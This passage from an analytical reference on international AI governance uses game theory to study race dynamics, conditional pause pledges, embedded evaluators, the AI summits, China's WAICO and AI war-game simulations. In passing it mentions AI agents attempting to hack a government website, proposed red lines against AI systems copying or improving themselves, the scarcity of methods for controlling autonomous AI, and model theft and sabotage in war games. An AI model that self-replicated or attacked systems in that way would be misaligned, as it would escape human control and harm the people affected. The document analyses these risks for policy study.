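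A conditional promise can solve this problem in theory. In the prisoner's dilemma table at the start of this reference, each player got 2 if both held back, 1 if both defected and 3 if it alone defected. If A could bind itself to hold back exactly when B does, B would get 2 by holding back and 1 by defecting, so it would hold back. This works only if A can see what B is doing and is actually bound by its promise, since A would still prefer to get 3 by defecting alone.

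*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that a developer pause some of its research whenever one of its models fails certain safety tests. Other developers would learn of the failure and pause related work, and nobody would resume until they had met agreed safety thresholds.

The condition can also become an excuse, because a single rival's refusal may be enough to cancel the promise. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint about an earlier Anthropic pledge, which applied only if every rival joined, and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

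Anthropic had promised to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it revised its safety policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the race models, a firm that is far ahead can slow down without losing, which explains the appeal of this condition. But the condition also lets Anthropic continue when the race is close, and several of those models find that close races are the most dangerous.

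In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories argued that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). They also sought government support for an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes pacing to mean controlling when AI systems above a set capability are developed. The letter does not bind any company, but its signatories have some bargaining power because frontier firms compete fiercely for people like them.

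Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Then companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

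The order of these steps makes sense because evaluators could supply the information that a conditional promise depends on. They could also help firms discover sooner that a rival is cheating, and quick detection sustained restraint in RAND's repeated game. Amodei adds that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, so governments control the legal permission that firms would need to agree on restraint.

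Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers, while an evaluator invited by a firm can lose its access if it becomes too critical. He wants governments to require other firms to accept evaluators. Such a requirement would remove much of this weakness if it also applied to Anthropic.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic's evaluators had begun work by the end of November. He now proposed a law with mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on using AI to build better AI. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. The company said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to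 make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

The six-week delay didn't depend on anyone else's behaviour, which makes it more meaningful than a conditional promise. But it was short, roughly a third of the four-month lead that Epoch AI estimated the best models had over open-weight ones.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company's products kept appearing on schedule. The author still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because its share prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Securities law, which has nothing to do with AI, is currently the best outside check on the claimed delay.

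| Promise in 2026 | Condition | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revised pause policy | No pause without a significant lead | The wording, but not how Anthropic judges its lead |
| Employees' letter | None, since it binds no firm | Who signed |
| Embedded evaluators | None for Anthropic; OpenAI promised to match | Whether they are in place, and whatever they are free to publish |
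| White House accord | None | Whether a firm names its auditor and board committee |
| Anthropic's training delay | None | Statements to investors, but not the original or new start date |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | None | Nothing, unless an evaluator confirms it |

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a race to the top. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, scarce engineers are using some of their bargaining power to promote safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to have this influence, which pushes its rivals to race too. He also suspects that some recruits name a safety practice because they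 think Anthropic wants to hear it.

Anthropic has asked for binding rules, and OpenAI has supported shutdown controls and annual independent audits in California, so Chesterman's claim that those with leverage have little interest in regulation needs some revision. His essay explains such support partly by large companies' hope that friendly regulation will strengthen their position and raise their competitors' costs. A delay that applied equally to every frontier developer would tend to keep the current leaders in front. Anthropic's behaviour so far fits both sincere concern and self-interest, and its response to a rule that would end its lead would better distinguish the two.

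### What universities still have

Universities used to build the leading models. Chesterman notes that they released most machine-learning models in 2014, but by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models Stanford tracked. In 2021 the US government gave $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone. About 70% of new AI PhDs now go into industry, up from 20% two decades earlier.

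Academics lack frontier models of their own, so they often have to study a product that its maker can change or withdraw. They can examine open-weight models freely, but those are usually some months behind the newest models. A university therefore can't threaten to build a rival system, and it can't easily tell a government what the newest models can do.

Universities are still important to basic research. The 2025 *AI Index* found that academia remained the largest source of the most highly cited AI papers. But this research gives universities less bargaining power than it might, because they publish the results and firms can read them even during a dispute.

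Other organisations also offer the independent judgement that universities provide. Amodei named METR, a non-profit research organisation, as an example of an outside evaluator. Transluce, another research laboratory, examined the attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website in September. Universities have some advantages over such organisations, since tenured professors don't need a firm's goodwill to keep their jobs. But an evaluator needs staff who can work inside a company for months, and non-profits can provide them more easily than university departments can.

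Training researchers is the hardest of these functions to replace. Firms can teach a new employee how their systems work, but they rarely take someone through five years of doctoral study. But a single university has little power, because firms can recruit from many others. In the worked coalition example, two interchangeable universities doubled their combined share by bargaining as one. Real universities, however, compete for students, grants and corporate donations, and they have never tried to withhold their graduates from AI firms.

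A whole country's university system is harder to replace, although China has made progress. A 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston for Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China for study or work. China can evidently train a frontier AI team mostly at home, so American universities no longer control training that it can't get elsewhere.

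The United States depends more on foreign talent, and its government has made that talent harder to recruit. The Institute of International Education found that the number of new international students at US universities fell by 17% in autumn 2025. In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which universities and technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. If 60% of the students entering a doctoral programme come from abroad and their number falls by 17%, the intake shrinks by about 10%, and firms would have fewer new PhDs to hire in the early 2030s.

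Researchers already in the United States seem less likely to leave. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 were still at US institutions in 2025. Restrictions on students therefore harm the United States mainly by reducing the number who arrive, and other countries can take advantage of this by offering those students places.

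Funding gives the US government much more leverage over universities than over AI firms, because few universities could replace their federal grants. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it had plenty of other customers. In 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in research grants to Harvard and tried to stop it from enrolling foreign students. Harvard sued and won in the lower courts. Columbia, facing the loss of about $400 million in grants, agreed to pay $221 million and accept an outside monitor.

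Congress sometimes protects universities from funding cuts. The administration asked it to cut the 2026 budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic computer science, by more than half. Congress approved about $8.75 billion, slightly less than the year before. But a one-year budget is still a poor basis for hiring a professor or starting a five-year project, and the frontier firms can offer a worried researcher a job immediately.

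## Convening bodies: what theory predicts and what the record shows

A summit or an international organisation usually can't order a government to license a chip or a firm to delay a model. But it can choose whom to invite and what they discuss, publish a text, and sometimes collect information. These powers are enough to change what the players do in some games but not in others.

### How talk can change a choice

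Players sometimes want to make the same choice and only need to know which one. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without arranging it first. Most picked Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point, which each player chooses because it expects the others to choose it. A convener can create a focal point by writing it into a declaration. If ten governments want a common definition of a dangerous AI capability and don't much mind which, they will probably adopt the first one that a summit publishes.

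A convener can also recommend a different action to each player. The recommendations form a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by following its own when the others follow theirs. Traffic lights work this way. A driver with a green light goes because she expects the driver with a red one to stop.

In one version of the race between two countries, a second racer added so much danger that the game became Chicken. A country got 77 by racing alone, 70 if both held back, 53 by holding back alone and 50 if both raced. If neither can commit first, then in the equilibrium where both behave alike, each races with a probability of 70%. Both race about half the time, and each averages 58.1. A mediator can raise that average to 65 by tossing a coin in public and telling one country to race and the other to hold back. Both obey, because disobeying would reduce the first country's payoff from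 77 to 70 and the second's from 53 to 50.

The mediator can't always tell both countries to hold back, because each would then race to get 77. It can recommend joint restraint at most 18% of the time, and only if neither country knows what the other has been told. This raises the average only to about 66, and few international bodies have a strong enough reputation for secrecy and fairness to try it. Governments use a much cruder version when they take turns as chair.

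Trusted information can matter more. In the worked race with a shared cost of 20, a country should hold back only if it is at least 60% confident that its rival will. If it starts at 50%, and an inspection body clears 90% of countries that are holding back and 40% of those that are racing, a report clearing the rival raises its confidence to 69%. The body could clear up to 60% of racing countries and its report would still raise confidence to the 60% threshold. With a shared cost of 13, however, the threshold is 92%, and the body could clear no more than 7.5% of racing countries. A mediocre inspector is therefore good enough for some agreements but almost useless for others, and one that clears every country to avoid giving offence provides no information.

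A scientific report about AI's dangers can change what a country thinks is at stake, though it doesn't reveal what a rival is doing. In the same example, the race was a prisoner's dilemma only if the shared cost was below 12. A government that raises its estimate from 5 to 20 after reading the report will no longer want to race against a restrained rival.

The chair's control of the agenda can decide a vote. Suppose three equal groups of states have these preferences:

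| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety limits | Shared access | No rules |
| 2 | Shared access | No rules | Safety limits |
| 3 | No rules | Safety limits | Shared access |

Each option would lose a majority vote to one of the others. If the chair first puts limits against access, limits win and then lose to no rules. If the chair first puts access against no rules, access wins and then loses to limits. The option the chair saves for the final vote wins, provided that each group votes for the option it prefers at every stage.

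AI summits adopt their texts by consensus, so the chair's power comes from drafting the text. On the last evening, each delegation compares the draft with having no declaration at all, and many will accept a text that is only slightly better. The guest list also matters because every country on it can object. If each country independently has a 95% chance of accepting a strong clause, the clause has a 60% chance of surviving among 10 countries, 24% among 28 and 1% among 88.

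Finally, a convener can link issues so that a country that loses on one gains on another. Suppose country A gains 8 from a testing rule and country B loses 3, while B gains 7 from access to computing power and A loses 4. B would block the testing rule and A would block the access measure, but both gain 4 if the measures are adopted together.

A focal point or a coin toss, like the announcement in the first payoff table, doesn't change either side's best choice in a prisoner's dilemma. The convener has to change the payoffs, for example by linking restraint to something worth more than the gain from racing, or help members detect cheating sooner. In a coordination game, it only has to raise each side's trust above the threshold. Meetings should therefore be good at producing shared definitions, reports and contact channels, but bad at producing limits that members would want to break.

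### A partnership that could not discuss policy

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began as a proposal from Canada and France in 2017. According to Backovsky and Bryson, its founders apparently wanted an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The first Trump administration feared that regulation would hold back innovation, and it demanded a clause in GPAI's terms of reference. Under the clause, GPAI was to work on applying AI and an existing set of principles "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy".

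People first took this clause to mean that GPAI couldn't make binding policy as the EU does. Its steering committee read the clause much more broadly and, for at least the first three years, did not let GPAI's experts study AI governance. This astonished observers at the UN, who had thought governance was GPAI's whole purpose.

Joanna Bryson was one of those experts, nominated by Germany, so the account is an insider's, but one who found GPAI frustrating. She and Backovsky acknowledge that some experts thrived and produced excellent work. But GPAI told its experts to choose their own problems and volunteer their time, whereas most organisations that consult experts bring them questions. The steering committee then picked projects without explaining how. In most countries the experts had little contact with the authorities that had nominated them. At the first two annual meetings they sat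 in the audience, cut off from the governments they were supposed to advise. Japan improved this when it hosted the 2022 meeting, where the member governments spent much of their time trying to persuade one member to admit a new country.

The members also disagreed about what GPAI was for. A US official called it "a good counter to China", while some experts thought governments had created it to learn how to negotiate with technology companies. Others had heard that it should produce attractive public goods so that more countries would want to join the liberal democracies.

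GPAI is therefore a poor test of what talk can achieve. It couldn't offer a focal point, because its committee had ruled out norms, and it had no reliable way to get information to decision-makers. American interests explain the clause, but the committee itself chose to read it broadly, which weakened GPAI more than its strongest member required.

In July 2024 the members merged GPAI into the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, and kept the GPAI name. The Trump administration, which had demanded the GPAI clause, had also supported the AI principles that the OECD published in 2019. It may have objected less to norms than to a second body writing them.

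### How the IPCC overcame American reluctance

The founding of the IPCC went differently, although the US government was at least as reluctant. Ronald Reagan's administration rejected the idea of such a panel outright in 1985 but helped to found one three years later. Backovsky and Bryson, who rely on Tana Johnson's book *Organizational Progeny* (2014), credit American and international officials with persuading the administration that a panel would be useful. The officials built it on two existing UN bodies, one for the environment and one for meteorology. Neither worked well, but together they supplied a political and a technical side.

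Shardul Agrawala's history of the panel's origins (1998) gives a less flattering reason for the change of mind. Some American officials preferred a panel of governments to a group of independent scientists who might reach conclusions Washington couldn't influence. Governments nominate the IPCC's authors and approve each report's summary line by line. On this reading, the officials who designed the panel achieved more by finding a form that suited the United States than they would have by persuasion alone.

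The IPCC's first report appeared in 1990, and governments signed a framework treaty on climate change two years later. Global carbon dioxide emissions have still risen by more than half since then. The panel gave governments a shared account of the danger, but each still gained by letting others cut emissions. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC, which can continue without the country but can't make it heed the panel's findings.

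### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits are a better test than GPAI because different hosts invited many of the same governments within a little over two years.

| Summit | Who signed the main text | Main promises | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | An expert report on the science; government tests of new models, agreed by a smaller group without China | Reports in 2024, 2025 and 2026; some tests before release, from 2024 |
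| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China; 16 firms signed separate commitments | Published safety policies from the firms; a network of public safety institutes | Twelve firms with policies by March 2025; the network first met in November 2024 |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India but not the United States or Britain | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | A foundation for public-interest AI with $400 million |
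| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | Wider access to AI; shared tools and data on how people use AI | Voluntary programmes, with no penalty for doing nothing |

Britain wanted to discuss catastrophic risks, and it invited China despite objections from some of its own politicians. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) call the invitation prudent because wide participation on some issues can temper great-power rivalry. China signed the declaration but did not join the agreement on testing new models, which dealt with access to models from mostly American firms.

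Britain and the United States announced their own safety institutes around the time of the summit, and other governments followed. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) traces the network of institutes back to Bletchley. The network has survived changes of government in both countries. In 2025 Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name. The network later removed the word too and now describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science. The institutes still run joint tests, which supply the kind of trusted information that can raise confidence. But China has never been a member, so the tests do little to build trust between the United States and China, the two countries in the race models.

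At Seoul, the firms also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. A firm in a close race would want to break this promise. Anthropic, one of the signatories, has since weakened its own pledge to pause.

The agenda then changed with the host. France used its AI Action Summit to advertise investment, and India focused its AI Impact Summit on development. In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit declaration. Vice President JD Vance warned there that too much regulation could kill the industry, while Britain objected that the text was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

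The United States signed the New Delhi text a year later under the same president, so a change of administration can't explain why it refused one declaration and accepted the other. The New Delhi text was less demanding. This fits the arithmetic of consensus, in which a demanding clause is much less likely to survive with 88 signatories than with 28. The fit is only rough, because India had also chosen subjects on which governments disagreed less.

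Vague wording can produce agreement that means very little. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, give the example of fairness, a principle that every member of the G20 group of large economies supports. The EU took it to require a ban on facial recognition, while China allowed systems that recognise a person's ethnicity in the name of social stability. Similarly, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. By early 2023, fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency to put it into practice, and the others faced no consequences.

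### Scientific panels and private talks

The expert report promised at Bletchley became the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to *Time*, the United States withheld its support from the second edition in February 2026. The experts published it anyway. An information body can survive losing a major member more easily than an agreement on restraint can, because a report is just as accurate without that member's signature.

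The UN has set up a larger panel with a wider membership. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved its 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. They come from every region, serve for three years and are independent of governments and companies, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Bengio co-chairs this panel too. The panel's independence gives it more freedom than the IPCC's authors have, but it also means governments haven't committed themselves to its findings line by line.

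The panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026. The panel found few methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems, and concluded that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. According to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), it also counted more than 40 frameworks and ethical guidelines for AI, which it described as fragmented and rarely tested for effectiveness. Its figures for the US and Chinese shares of AI computing power were those Pilz and colleagues had published a year earlier. The panel can bring existing research to governments that would otherwise miss it, but it has no inspectors and no right to see unreleased models. A full report should follow in 2027.

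Governments discussed the preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Companies, academics and civil society groups also took part, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The General Assembly's founding resolution limits both the panel and the dialogue to non-military uses of AI. This makes them easier for the great powers to accept, but it excludes military AI, where second place in the race may be worth least.

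Scientists also meet without any official mandate. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell have met Chinese colleagues including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines, including a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In a separate series, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have held talks on AI and national security since 2019. Academics are well placed to hold such meetings because they can explore an idea without committing their government to it. Universities therefore have a role that doesn't depend on owning a frontier model.

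The Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists met from 1957, suggest that private talks can give negotiators new options but may not settle the disagreements between their governments. In 1962 participants proposed using sealed automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet government took up the idea in its negotiations with the United States. Because the two governments still couldn't agree on how many on-site inspections to allow, they settled in 1963 for a treaty that didn't cover underground tests and so didn't need inspectors.

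The AI dialogues have reached a similar stage. Bessent expected the official US-China dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models, which the scientists had been discussing for years. Their discussions may have influenced the official agenda, but officials had other reasons to be interested in testing. Campaigners who called for red lines at the UN in September 2025 wanted an international agreement by the end of 2026. The Shenzhen summit, six weeks before that deadline, left even minimal safeguards undefined.

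### China's new organisation

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. No G7 or EU member joined, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*.

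More countries have signed since. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran agreed to join in August and that its representatives proposed a department for AI ethics at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, puts the number of signatories at 38. It gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so the date may apply only to Russia.

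The Chinese government holds the official copy of the agreement, and the headquarters is in Shanghai. China therefore has most of a convener's advantages, including influence over the agenda and who is invited. It is also the only founding member that has developers near the frontier. It can link issues by offering models, training and perhaps computing power to countries that support its preferred rules. The Business Times argues that WAICO could shape how countries use AI even without formal authority. That is plausible for technical standards, because a country that builds its public services on Chinese models has a reason to adopt the standards that go with them.

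WAICO can't slow a race between the United States and China while the United States stays outside. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join shortly before the Shenzhen summit. China risked little by asking, because the United States would either enter a body that China had designed or give China a refusal to point to. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* described a similar choice in 2025. It contrasts a Chinese plan to build global AI governance through the UN with an American plan to work mainly with allies, and suggests that China had challenged the United States to take part or look obstructionist.

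UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He has to bring the same developing countries to the UN's own dialogue, so he had good reason to treat WAICO as a partner.

### One body or many?

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI proposed an international agency for superintelligence modelled on the IAEA, and Guterres supported the idea. Backovsky and Bryson also want a central agency. In 2024, Klein and Patrick wrote that the search for a single institution had faded.

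Some researchers expect AI governance to become a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with different members and purposes, none of which has authority over the rest. Climate governance already works this way, with separate treaties, scientific bodies and funds. They distinguish four tasks: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and providing collective security. A body with universal membership might suit the scientific work, while a small group with the relevant technology might do better at collective security. Members can start with non-binding texts, which they can adopt and revise faster than treaties.

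Kerry and colleagues, writing for Brookings, compare such a system to the internet, where traffic takes another path if one connection fails. They see duplication as useful because it lets governments try several approaches and keep the ones that work. Roberts and colleagues call the present arrangement a weak regime complex because its parts mostly work separately, but they too would strengthen the existing bodies before creating an ambitious new one.

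Overlapping bodies are well suited to research but much less so to enforcing limits. Suppose five bodies each have a 40% chance of producing a good scientific report. The chance that at least one succeeds is 92%, and everyone can read its report. Now suppose three blocs must each enforce a limit on dangerous training runs, and each has an 80% chance of doing so. The chance that all three succeed is only 51%, and a developer can move to any bloc that fails. Kerry and colleagues recognise part of this when they write that no broad agreement on military AI is possible unless the United States and China agree first.

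When there are several venues, a player can also choose the one that suits it, which Klein and Patrick call forum shopping. Russia promotes its approach to AI through the UN dialogue, WAICO and regional groups, according to Клерк.ру. The United States, which voted against the UN panel, prefers narrower groups such as Pax Silica, a US-led coalition to secure the supply chains for chips and AI.

Suppose two groups of states could make a joint agreement worth 100, and each would get 20 without one. The Nash bargaining solution gives each of them 50. If the first group builds its own organisation and can then get 40 without a joint agreement, its share rises to 60 and the other's falls to 40. The second group then has a reason to build one too. Once both have done so, they are back to 50 each, but each would now lose only 10 if the talks failed, instead of 30. Neither has gained bargaining power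 over the other, and both have less reason to keep the talks from failing.

Rival forums can also destroy a focal point. Suppose two countries each get 3 if both use its own testing standard, 2 if both use the other's, and nothing if they use different ones. A single respected body would help both countries by publishing either standard, but if each country hosts a body that publishes that country's standard, they may be as uncertain as before about which one to use.

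### Do governments need a crisis?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, Chatham House, March 2026) argues that better summits can't solve the main problem, because the leading players' interests conflict. The United States sees no reason to constrain its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home. China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights. Middle powers want access to AI more than they want rules. Regulators also have far less money than the industry. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement its AI Act, while the paper cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will reach $527 billion in 2026.

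Rapid progress may therefore have to wait for a crisis that forces governments to act. The 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster led to international conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter capital rules for banks and the creation of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world financial system. But Wilkinson and colleagues don't expect a crisis to be enough. They find that the response works best when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist, and the main warning they draw from the COVID-19 pandemic is that the response was disjointed. They want governments to draft agreements in advance, name the conditions that would trigger emergency powers and set up back-channels between experts.

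In the race model, a crisis could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game by raising every government's estimate of the shared danger at once. Inspectors who made no difference before the crisis could then raise trust above the threshold. Summits and crises would complement each other, which weakens the case for treating summits as a failed alternative. But a crisis could also persuade governments that coming first is worth more. An AI system that disabled a power grid would show them both how dangerous AI is and how effective it could be as a weapon. If the gap between first and second place doubled from 60 to 120 as the shared cost rose to 20, the gain from racing would be 24, and the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

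The historical cases can't show how often crises lead to good rules, because Wilkinson and colleagues chose three well-known crises and studied the responses to them. A fair estimate would also have to include shocks after which governments did little. In places, the paper makes the more modest claim that limited coordination is possible in narrow areas and that crises guarantee nothing.

Events after March 2026 are a small test of the paper and give it weak support at most. A summer of AI security incidents preceded the White House accord and the announcement of an incident channel between the United States and China, both in September. But the accord is voluntary, and Beijing had already confirmed the AI dialogue in May, before the incidents. The incidents may have influenced the two governments' agenda, but they can't have caused the decision to talk. They were also much less damaging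 than Chernobyl, so they are poor evidence about a real catastrophe.

The summits have achieved more than a complete deadlock would suggest. Bletchley led to a scientific report, now in its second full edition, and to public institutes that can test models. Wilkinson and colleagues want these institutions in place before a crisis. Their pessimism about limits on frontier development is much better founded, because four summits have produced only promises that the firms can revise.

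### Convener or members?

A government that signs a text at a summit may have intended to do what the text says anyway. To credit the convener, an observer needs to find behaviour that the members' own interests don't explain.

The Seoul commitments provide some evidence that a summit can affect when firms act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published safety policies before the Seoul summit, so it can't explain why they did. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the first half of February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit, which was the deadline set in Seoul. xAI's was only a draft. Nothing obvious about the four firms' commercial interests changed in those two weeks, so the deadline is the best explanation for the timing. The timing doesn't show that the summit affected what the policies allow, and a firm that writes its own thresholds can choose ones that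 barely constrain it.

The change of hosts shows that a convener can determine what governments talk about. Researchers could test whether a convener also affects what governments do by checking whether countries that attended set up testing institutes sooner than similar countries that didn't. Countries that already cared about AI safety were more likely to accept an invitation, so the comparison would need to account for their earlier policies. Internal records would be better evidence. For the IPCC, historians can use such records to trace the Reagan administration's move from rejection to support and identify the officials who changed its position. Comparable records on Bletchley or Geneva may stay closed for decades.

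The strongest sign would be a convener that prevailed against its most powerful member. The IAEA contradicted the United States over Iraq in 2003, though it couldn't stop the invasion. WAICO would face a similar test if its secretariat published a critical safety assessment of a Chinese model, or if its members adopted a rule that China had opposed. The UN panel will be tested in 2027, when its full report may include findings that the United States, China or the firms would rather it left out.

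## War games, simulations and surveys

No government has yet had to decide whether to keep a treaty on advanced AI while a rival was close to building such AI. Researchers have instead studied that decision through war games, computer simulations and public surveys about trust.

### Adding firms to the game

In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) describe a game they had tried at more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 players at each. At first it had almost no rules. Players chose their own roles, and a facilitator decided what their actions achieved. In one session, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. The facilitator decided how fast the technology advanced, and the presidents reacted to each advance.

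The 2019 version has eight players, divided into pairs that represent two governments and two companies, Alphabet and Tencent. Each government has a president and a defence chief, and each company has a chief executive and a head of AI research. Every turn, the players negotiate and then choose public and secret actions. Each organisation has a limited supply of AI "talent" and rolls one die for every unit it assigns to a project. A chart called a technology tree shows which advances depend on which.

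Adding firms changed who controlled progress. A government that wanted a new capability now had to compete for talent or make a deal with a company, and the company had to choose between profitable products and risky basic research. Firms were the main addition to the game, but players were least prepared to portray them because they knew much less about what the head of a technology company can do than about what a US president can do.

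Avin and colleagues had some evidence for the method, citing experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who only tried to imagine the other side's position. Those researchers could check the predictions against what had actually happened, but nobody can yet do that for a race to build advanced AI.

### Intelligence Rising

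The role-play grew into Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects. Teams commit to their choices before learning the others' choices. The facilitator then works out the results using dice and each team's scores for money and for "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it must roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

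Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups, including university courses, think tanks and four AI companies. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included someone who worked, or was training to work, in AI development or governance. Twenty-one sessions were in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China.

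To find recurring patterns, three facilitators each listed what they remembered, then sorted their lists into twelve clusters with help from a fourth researcher who had not run any games. They could refresh their memories from a standard form, but had filled it in for only 17 of the 43 games. Because they had designed the game together and regularly exchanged experiences, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent observers would be. For most patterns, they report "often" or "in quite a few games" rather than a count.

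### Who arrives first

Often, more than one team reached transformative AI on the final turn. Each team then rolled separately to determine whether its system was safe, and one failure was enough for the game to end badly. If each of two systems has an 80% chance of being safe, for example, the chance that both are safe is 64%.

Near-simultaneous arrival would greatly reduce the first-mover advantage, but the rules make it more likely in play. Two-year turns are too long to distinguish a tie from a lead of seven months, which was Epoch AI's estimate of China's average lag. Facilitators also sometimes introduced a public breakthrough that any team could build on. The pattern is therefore weak evidence of whether a real lead would last long enough to matter.

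The team or bloc in second place often refused to accept defeat, and in quite a few games it attacked to stop the leader from deploying its system. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that rivals would turn to sabotage, but not their hope that the threat of it would keep the peace. Military conflict never improved a game's outcome. It killed people, destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave the survivors a reason to hurry.

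Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that an agreement should guarantee both governments' autonomy, whichever comes first. Like greater resilience, such a guarantee would make coming second less harmful, and it would also weaken the loser's reason to attack. But it has the same commitment problem as the settlements that failed after 1945. The facilitators ask what would stop the winner from breaking its word once it had the technology. They suggest building safeguards into the AI systems, which would require rivals to cooperate on their most sensitive security work.

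### Theft and false promises

The facilitators list the theft of AI models or research secrets among the most common events across all their games. Late in a game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in hacking. A research leader with weak security could lose its advantage on the last turn.

In theory, theft might make restraint easier. Suppose theft raised the slower country's chance of winning from 30% to 42% in the RAND example with a shared cost of 5. The gain from racing would fall from 12 to 4.8, just below the shared cost, and joint restraint would become stable. This works only if the leader expects the theft. In the games, the victims often discovered it too late to change their plans, and the sudden loss of a lead set off new attacks or hurried talks.

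In a few games, the players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator could then tell each team how hard the agreed inspections would make cheating, and ask it in secret whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity broke the agreement.

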